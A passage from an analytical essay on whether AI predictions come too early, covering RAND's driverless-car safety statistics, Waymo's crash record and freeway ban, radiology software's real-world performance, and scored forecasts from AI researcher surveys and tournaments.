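If *r* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ when *r* is very small. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse than *r*, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would do so only 5% of the time. Setting e⁻ʳⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. With *r* at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive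 that far.

This version of the test requires the fewest miles because it assumes that nobody dies. Human drivers would average three deaths over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as people would pass only one time in 20. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet was 20% better than human drivers.

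| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

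The distance in the first row is about 3 divided by the rate, so proving a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles, which for deaths would be 2.75 billion. Rarer failures also slow improvement. Engineers learn from a car's failures, so once these are ten times rarer, engineers must wait ten times as long to collect the same number. They also keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

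Large safety improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of proving it safer. A fleet with a death rate only 5% lower would need 215 billion miles.

The 12.5-year figure also depends on having only 100 cars. At RAND's pace, a fleet of 4,000 could drive 275 million miles in about four months, but a company would have to build thousands of cars before it knew whether they were safe enough to use. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test-driving alone, and recommended simulations, small pilot services and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

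The calculation is a good reason to expect driverless services to expand slowly, but it does not mean they had to wait to start. A company can check its crash and injury rates after a few million miles, start a small service and collect the rest of the evidence while carrying passengers, which is roughly what Waymo did.

### Three failures on real roads

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona (Streetsblog USA, *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, 2026). She was pushing a bicycle at night, away from a crossing. People cross roads this way every day, but federal investigators found that Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians who cross in such places. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to catch the software's mistakes, did not brake in time.

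The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused trouble even though Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. In a statement quoted by Brooks, Waymo said it had introduced the requests for human confirmation as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, too many cars requested confirmation at once. Neither testing cars one at a time nor multiplying the usual number of requests by the number of cars would have revealed this problem. Waymo's solution was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature that should have become unnecessary before Waymo had so many cars on the road.

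The construction-zone failures are more worrying because Waymo had already tried to fix them. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

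On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. A spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the recent incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides in its other cities. To end the ban, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other complicated situations. The ban also covers driverless tests, so Waymo plans to keep testing with a specialist in the car.

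Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo had driven on the state's freeways for years before it offered public rides there. Even after those years of testing, a recall and a two-month pause, the cars were still not dependable around roadworks. A single car may rarely meet a closed lane with workers in it, but a fleet that gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week will meet such lanes regularly.

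### Waymo's crash record

The evidence from ordinary city streets is much more favourable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates, covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, with human benchmarks based on police records and state mileage data, matched to the same places and to similar vehicles and roads.

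Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

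Waymo has since updated the figures to cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The estimate has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so luck is a very poor explanation for the reduction.

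Waymo supplied the mileage for this research and its own staff did much of the analysis, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, because a robotaxi company reports almost everything, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With so few crashes, chance could have skewed this estimate, and the true reduction may be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

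The estimated reduction in crashes for each city depends heavily on the method. IIHS found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The two sets of figures count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain IIHS's low figure for San Francisco. The overall reduction is therefore much more certain than the figure for any one city.

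Both comparisons exclude freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily better than a careful, sober driver.

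Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and an airbag in another car can go off whether or not the Waymo has a passenger.

The figures do not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Their test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo must have passed that distance in July 2026, since its cars were driving about 11 million miles a month in California alone, but it groups deaths with serious injuries, so the figures do not show whether the record is free of deaths. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways, so it is a poor match for city taxis.

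Crash rates also leave out other kinds of failure. The cars that entered the closure on Route 101 hit nobody, so none of these comparisons would count them. Streetsblog USA mentions Waymos that have passed school buses, parked in bike lanes and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo can be much safer than human drivers on the streets it serves and still make mistakes that few people would make.

### Radiology software outside the laboratory

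A good result on one set of images does not show how a program will perform in another hospital. CheXNet, for example, seemed ready for hospitals in 2017 after it beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Mousa writes that it was free, ran on a single consumer graphics card and could classify an X-ray in under a second.

Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when researchers test a program on images from places other than where it was trained. One pneumonia program trained on a single hospital's X-rays did substantially worse at a second hospital. Hospitals use different scanners and record their data differently, and a program can learn to rely on details peculiar to one hospital. Many developers don't check for this. Of the programs in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

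The images used for training are also unusually easy. Developers often leave out dark, blurry or oddly angled scans, and patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia-detection program struggled with mild cases and with other lung conditions that resemble pneumonia. A radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks in the image. Any radiologist would recognise staples, but the program needed training examples of them.

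Good test results had already proved misleading for older mammography software. In trials, radiologists who used it were more accurate than radiologists working alone, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Researchers then examined 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In a later review of many studies, the software led doctors to call back 10% more women without raising the detection rate, whereas adding a second human reader raised the detection rate and slightly reduced the number of women called back.

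This gap exists partly because cancer is rare. Suppose a program flags 90% of mammograms with cancer and 10% of those without it. In a test where half of the mammograms show cancer, 90% of its warnings are correct. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, only about 4% are correct. The program is far less useful to a doctor in screening, even though it is equally accurate in both settings.

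Software can also change how doctors read scans. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same images without prompts and found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers that the software had missed, which suggests that doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Another study, of 27 radiologists, found essentially no relationship between their accuracy on a standard set of mammograms and their accuracy with real patients. Even if a test is fair, beating radiologists in it is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that software would outperform them in practice.

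Models from 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap between test results and clinical performance, most clearly in breast screening. The Swedish trial succeeded in routine screening, where the older programs had failed. If low scores from the software had made radiologists less careful, more cancers should have appeared between screenings. The researchers saw no increase, although they could not rule out a modest one.

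The evidence is weaker for other scans. Alibaba's abdominal CT model also did well on real examinations, and its large training set should include more unusual cases than those of older programs. But using a program on a different group of patients is still a problem, as the prostate MRI program's conflicting results on unnecessary biopsies showed.

### Technology, rules, cost and trust

Technical difficulty, not regulation, explains most of the delay for cars. Even in Arizona, which placed few restrictions on driverless cars, Waymo did not open its service to the Phoenix public until three years after Brin's date. No company sells a fully autonomous car anywhere in the world. California's freeway ban held Waymo back, but the DMV imposed it because the cars kept driving into construction zones.

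In radiology, too, the technology was the main obstacle at first, though the rules on clearance and liability matter more now that the programs are better.

Cost helps to explain why working systems spread slowly. A robotaxi company has to pay for expensive sensors, remote staff and miles driven without passengers, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether it makes a profit. A hospital has to check each program before relying on it, even though the program often makes only one diagnosis. In a 2025 survey cited by Mousa, only 19% of respondents who had begun using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. Better and broader models should reduce the cost of checking programs, since one could then do the work of dozens.

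Public trust has mattered less than many people expected. In February 2016, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* warned that the backlash from an inevitable crash could "put a stop to the industry". Crashes led Uber to suspend its tests and GM to suspend Cruise's service, but the industry survived, and Waymo's passengers now take more than half a million trips a week.

### What forecasters could have known

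Anyone making a promise about cars in the second half of 2016 could have read RAND's calculation. Kalra and Paddock published it three to five months before BMW, Ford and Lyft's Zimmer made their predictions for 2021. Kalra and Paddock cited a 2014 article by Lee Gomes in *MIT Technology Review*, subtitled "Impressive Progress Hides Major Limitations of Google's Quest for Automated Driving". The basic mathematics was much older. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bernard Ladkin remarks that some members had been "dealing with such calculations for decades".

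These warnings did not imply a date. They gave little reason to doubt a prediction as modest as Brin's, but strong reason to doubt that a company with no driverless service could have a large one within five years, because it would need to find and fix rare failures while its fleet grew. A forecaster could have allowed time for those failures even though nobody could have listed them in advance.

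Hinton also had the disappointing results from American clinics, the 2004 trial and a 2011 review available to him when he spoke. The review found that doctors were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a computer gave them incorrect guidance than when they worked unaided. Hinton could reasonably have expected deep learning to outperform the older software, and it eventually did. But his advice to stop training radiologists depended on success in tests carrying over quickly to hospitals, and he had little reason to assume it would.

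Hinton could also have allowed for the time a proper trial takes. The Swedish researchers took four years and nine months from enrolling their first women to publishing their results on missed cancers. Even if excellent software had existed when he spoke, a trial like that would have taken almost all of his five years.

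## Whether AI predictions in general come too early

Forecasts recorded before anyone knew the outcomes do not show that AI predictions generally come too early. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted about the right number of milestones for the next few years. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics. Some forecasts about deploying AI do look too early, but there are too few to establish a pattern.

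### Why famous misses are a poor sample

Any group of forecasters would look bad if judged only by famous failures like Hinton's and Musk's. Suppose 100 forecasters each give a different event a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, and they are perfectly calibrated. About 50 of the events will not happen in time. If journalists write about only ten of those, readers will see ten misses out of ten.

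Selection also happens before the outcome is known, because people with bold views are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who predicted AI in public statements gave earlier dates than demographically similar people who answered surveys. Surveys have a milder version of this problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

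A less obvious bias comes from scoring predictions too soon. Suppose an event will happen in ten years, and forecasters' estimates are spread evenly from one year to 19, so that their average is exactly right. After five years, only the forecasts of five years or less have come due, and all of them have failed. The forecasts of 15 years or more are just as wrong, but nobody can know that yet. Scoring the forecasts at this point would give a 100% failure rate, with every miss too early, even though the group has no bias. Brooks's list of industry predictions has this problem too, even though he compiled it in advance.

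### Public predictions of human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI predictions has both of these weaknesses. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Two other researchers had found these predictions by searching the literature back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

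Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories. The first was that experts expect human-level AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. The data did not support this, as only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second was that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, and this had some support. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The two groups' predictions looked almost identical, so expertise seemed to add little. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts perform best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and hardly anyone gets that feedback on human-level AI.

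Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Nobody had built human-level AI by then, so every prediction that had come due was bound to fail, and these failures don't show a bias towards early dates. The early predictions also came from a few outspoken people. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to count his whole survey as one prediction in their collection.

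The collection is better evidence of disagreement. Experts' predicted dates were often 50 years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong, whether too early or too late.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), allows a fairer test. In May and June 2016, a few months before Hinton spoke in Toronto, they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Respondents gave probabilistic forecasts of AI capability, estimating when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

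Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. For eight tasks, the date by which the typical respondent gave an even chance of feasibility had passed. Four of those eight had become feasible, as expected from even chances. The four that had not were folding laundry and three challenges involving computer games. Another six tasks had become feasible early, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as a person.

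Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have done better with different dates. Their Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. The survey therefore shows no general bias toward dates that are too early or too late.

The score is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who gave every task a 28% chance, and so expected nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers had a good idea of how much progress to expect, though little idea which tasks AI would manage first. But Levermore rounded some of their probabilities down, which probably made their forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

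Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and she led a fourth in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI's dangers would not be especially likely to respond.

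In 2016, AI researchers as a group gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Their date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. The 13-year shift means that after ChatGPT's release, the researchers as a group thought their earlier dates had been too late. Unbiased forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a single shift does not prove bias.

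None of these dates is precise, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach a given level put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same as every task, and the 50% date was 2116. A forecast that is off by a factor of two may reflect the wording of the question more than the forecaster's beliefs.

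An earlier survey about paid work produced much shorter timelines. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Nobody has measured the true share, but 40% in 2023 looks much too high, because the total includes physical work such as nursing, cleaning and building. People at the conference on human-level AI gave the most optimistic answers, as we would expect if optimists are more likely to attend such a conference.

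### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included experts in AI and other relevant fields, as well as superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

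The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. The superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Participants also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, which covered competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across the four tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The tests weren't independent, since rapid progress in language models raised the scores on all of them, so the four misses may amount to one large surprise. If the tests had been independent, multiplying the experts' probabilities would give a chance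 of about 1 in 500 for all four outcomes.

The same tournament's forecasts about climate technology were too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology.

A later group predicted AI test results more accurately. At the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast how AI would do in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests, too low on two and too high on one. The group was far more optimistic about AI than most researchers, with half expecting machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, but it did not overestimate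 AI's progress overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. One question is about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

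### Open problems in mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematical research. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. That took about three years instead of 27, a delay ratio of 0.11.

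Forecasts made closer to the event were not much better. In October 2024, 17 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Under that question's rules, a proof made with human help would not count. But in November 2025, the median date for the next solution by anyone at all was September 2031, according to a list on the page for isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

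In August and September 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Sceptics on the panel argued that these problems need deep new concepts and that existing AI could only apply known techniques.

The panel's low figure for 2027 will probably still turn out to be right, because the question counts a proof as a solution only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed this rule and gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through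 His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute took seven years to accept the one earlier solution. If it takes as long again, the official answer for 2030 will also be no, although the proof appeared in 2026.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some predictions are so hard. They distinguished progress through steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. They argued that nobody could sensibly date a proof of the hypothesis, so any estimate would need a very wide range. The outcome supports them, because the 2023 respondents' central estimate was far too late, but a forecaster with a wide enough range would have given 2026 some chance.

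### Truck driving

Researchers expected driverless trucks later than companies expected driverless cars. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by about 2027, about 11 years away. Within three months of the survey, BMW, Ford and Lyft's John Zimmer had all chosen 2021 for their driverless cars, about five years away. Trucks and cars pose different problems, but driving trucks is not obviously twice as hard. The researchers also answered privately and had nothing to sell.

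In May 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software kept driving. As of December 2026, driverless trucks still carry only a tiny share of American freight, and no company has one that can do all of a truck driver's work.

The event will therefore probably not happen by the researchers' date. That would be a mild miss, because they gave it only an even chance of happening by then. The survey question also covered only feasibility, so the small number of trucks on the road does not count against their forecast.

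The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the opposite mistake in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, which used driving in traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to automate. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much information that it was hard to see how programmers could reduce the decision to rules. Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads five years later, and Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo's biggest safety advantage over human drivers is now at intersections, where drivers make these left turns.

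Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their claim has no delay ratio. They were also partly right. They described the driver's task accurately, but they did not foresee that engineers would solve much of the problem by training software on examples instead of writing every rule.

### Test scores, deployment and jobs

These results suggest that people underestimate AI in tests and overestimate it in ordinary use. The expert panel's forecasts for robotaxis fit this pattern. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, and in 2025 the median expert expected them to provide 7.3% in 2027. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 and more than 500,000 in October 2026. If the market has stayed about the same size, driverless cars now have roughly 0.9% of it, and that share would have to grow about eightfold to meet the median forecast.

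Mayland expected only 2.2%, which now looks much more realistic. He thought the other experts had given too little attention to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

| Forecast | Type | Expected | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks, 2016 | Capability | About 9 feasible by February 2023 | 10 | About right |
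| Truck driving, 2016 | Capability | Even chance by about 2027 | Not yet the whole job | Probably a little early |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold, 2022 | Capability | 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 | Too late |
| Long-standing mathematical problems, 2023 | Capability | Even chance by about 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved in 2026 | Much too late |
| Five AI tests, 2024 | Capability | Scores for the end of 2025 | Two about right, two higher, one lower | Slightly late |
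| Revenue of three AI companies, 2024 | Deployment | $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too late |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing, 2025 | Deployment | 7.3% in 2027 | About 0.9% in October 2026 | Probably too early |

The data support only half of the pattern. Since 2022, forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics and language have clearly tended to be too late. But the table has only two forecasts about deployment, and they err in opposite directions. The revenue forecast, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date figure. Epoch AI estimates that correcting this figure would have raised the forecast to at most $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

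The evidence on job losses is weaker still, because none of these surveys and tournaments includes a scored forecast of jobs lost by a date that has passed. The belief that such forecasts come too early rests mainly on famous cases like Hinton's, which have the selection problem that surveys are meant to avoid.

The results fit better with a division between computer work and physical work. Forecasts have been too late for work done entirely on a computer, including selling access to AI models, and too early for work that needs machines in the physical world. The laundry task from 2016 also fits this pattern. But it is easy to find a pattern that fits seven results after seeing them, so this one needs testing on new forecasts, such as the panel's for 2027 and 2030.

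### What this means for current predictions

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in November 2026 that there was a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. He means an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. His forecast is about capability and gives a date and a probability, so it can be scored if people can agree on a test. Unlike Musk, Legg has kept his date fixed. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

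The expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Much of the gap between the panel and Legg comes from how they define it. Under the panel's definition, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

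Past forecasts give reasons to adjust Legg's estimate in both directions. Surveys have underestimated progress on mental tasks, which is a reason not to dismiss an early date. But Legg is a public figure at a company trying to build the technology, and people who make public predictions tend to give earlier dates than survey respondents do. Whether he is right will also depend on the hardest typical tasks, since an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still fail at something most office workers find easy. Rare situations on the road delayed driverless cars in a similar way.

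In May 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Nothing on that scale happened in the first year, but the five-year window runs until May 2030. "Could" does not commit him to a probability, so even a clear failure would be little evidence of how well calibrated he is.

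Suppose AI can help with 80% of what junior office workers do, and the amount of work grows by 25%. By the formula for radiologists, AI would have to save 75% of the time they spend on those tasks, in nearly every firm, to halve the number of workers needed. That is more than twice the saving per scan in the test of Alibaba's CT model.

But employers could cut junior jobs without automating most junior work. Suppose junior staff make up a fifth of a firm's workforce, and AI reduces the number of people the firm needs by 10%. If the firm makes the whole reduction by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted, it halves its entry-level jobs. Amodei's prediction about those jobs could therefore come true much more easily than the replacement claim behind Hinton's advice.

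The comparison with 2016 also fails because employers can adopt today's AI faster. Hinton extrapolated from programs that each did one narrow task, and carmakers had to build vehicles and prove them safe. An office can subscribe to a general-purpose model and try it on many kinds of work the same day. Most mistakes in a draft report don't injure anyone, and a manager can correct them before the report goes out. Few office jobs have rules like the FDA's for autonomous reading of scans, so the delays that protected radiologists should be shorter for office workers.

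Some of the same obstacles remain. Firms still have to answer for mistakes, and demand for work may rise when it gets cheaper, as happened with medical scans. Auditors and many lawyers must also sign their work, which protects their jobs more than those of the junior colleagues who used to prepare the drafts.
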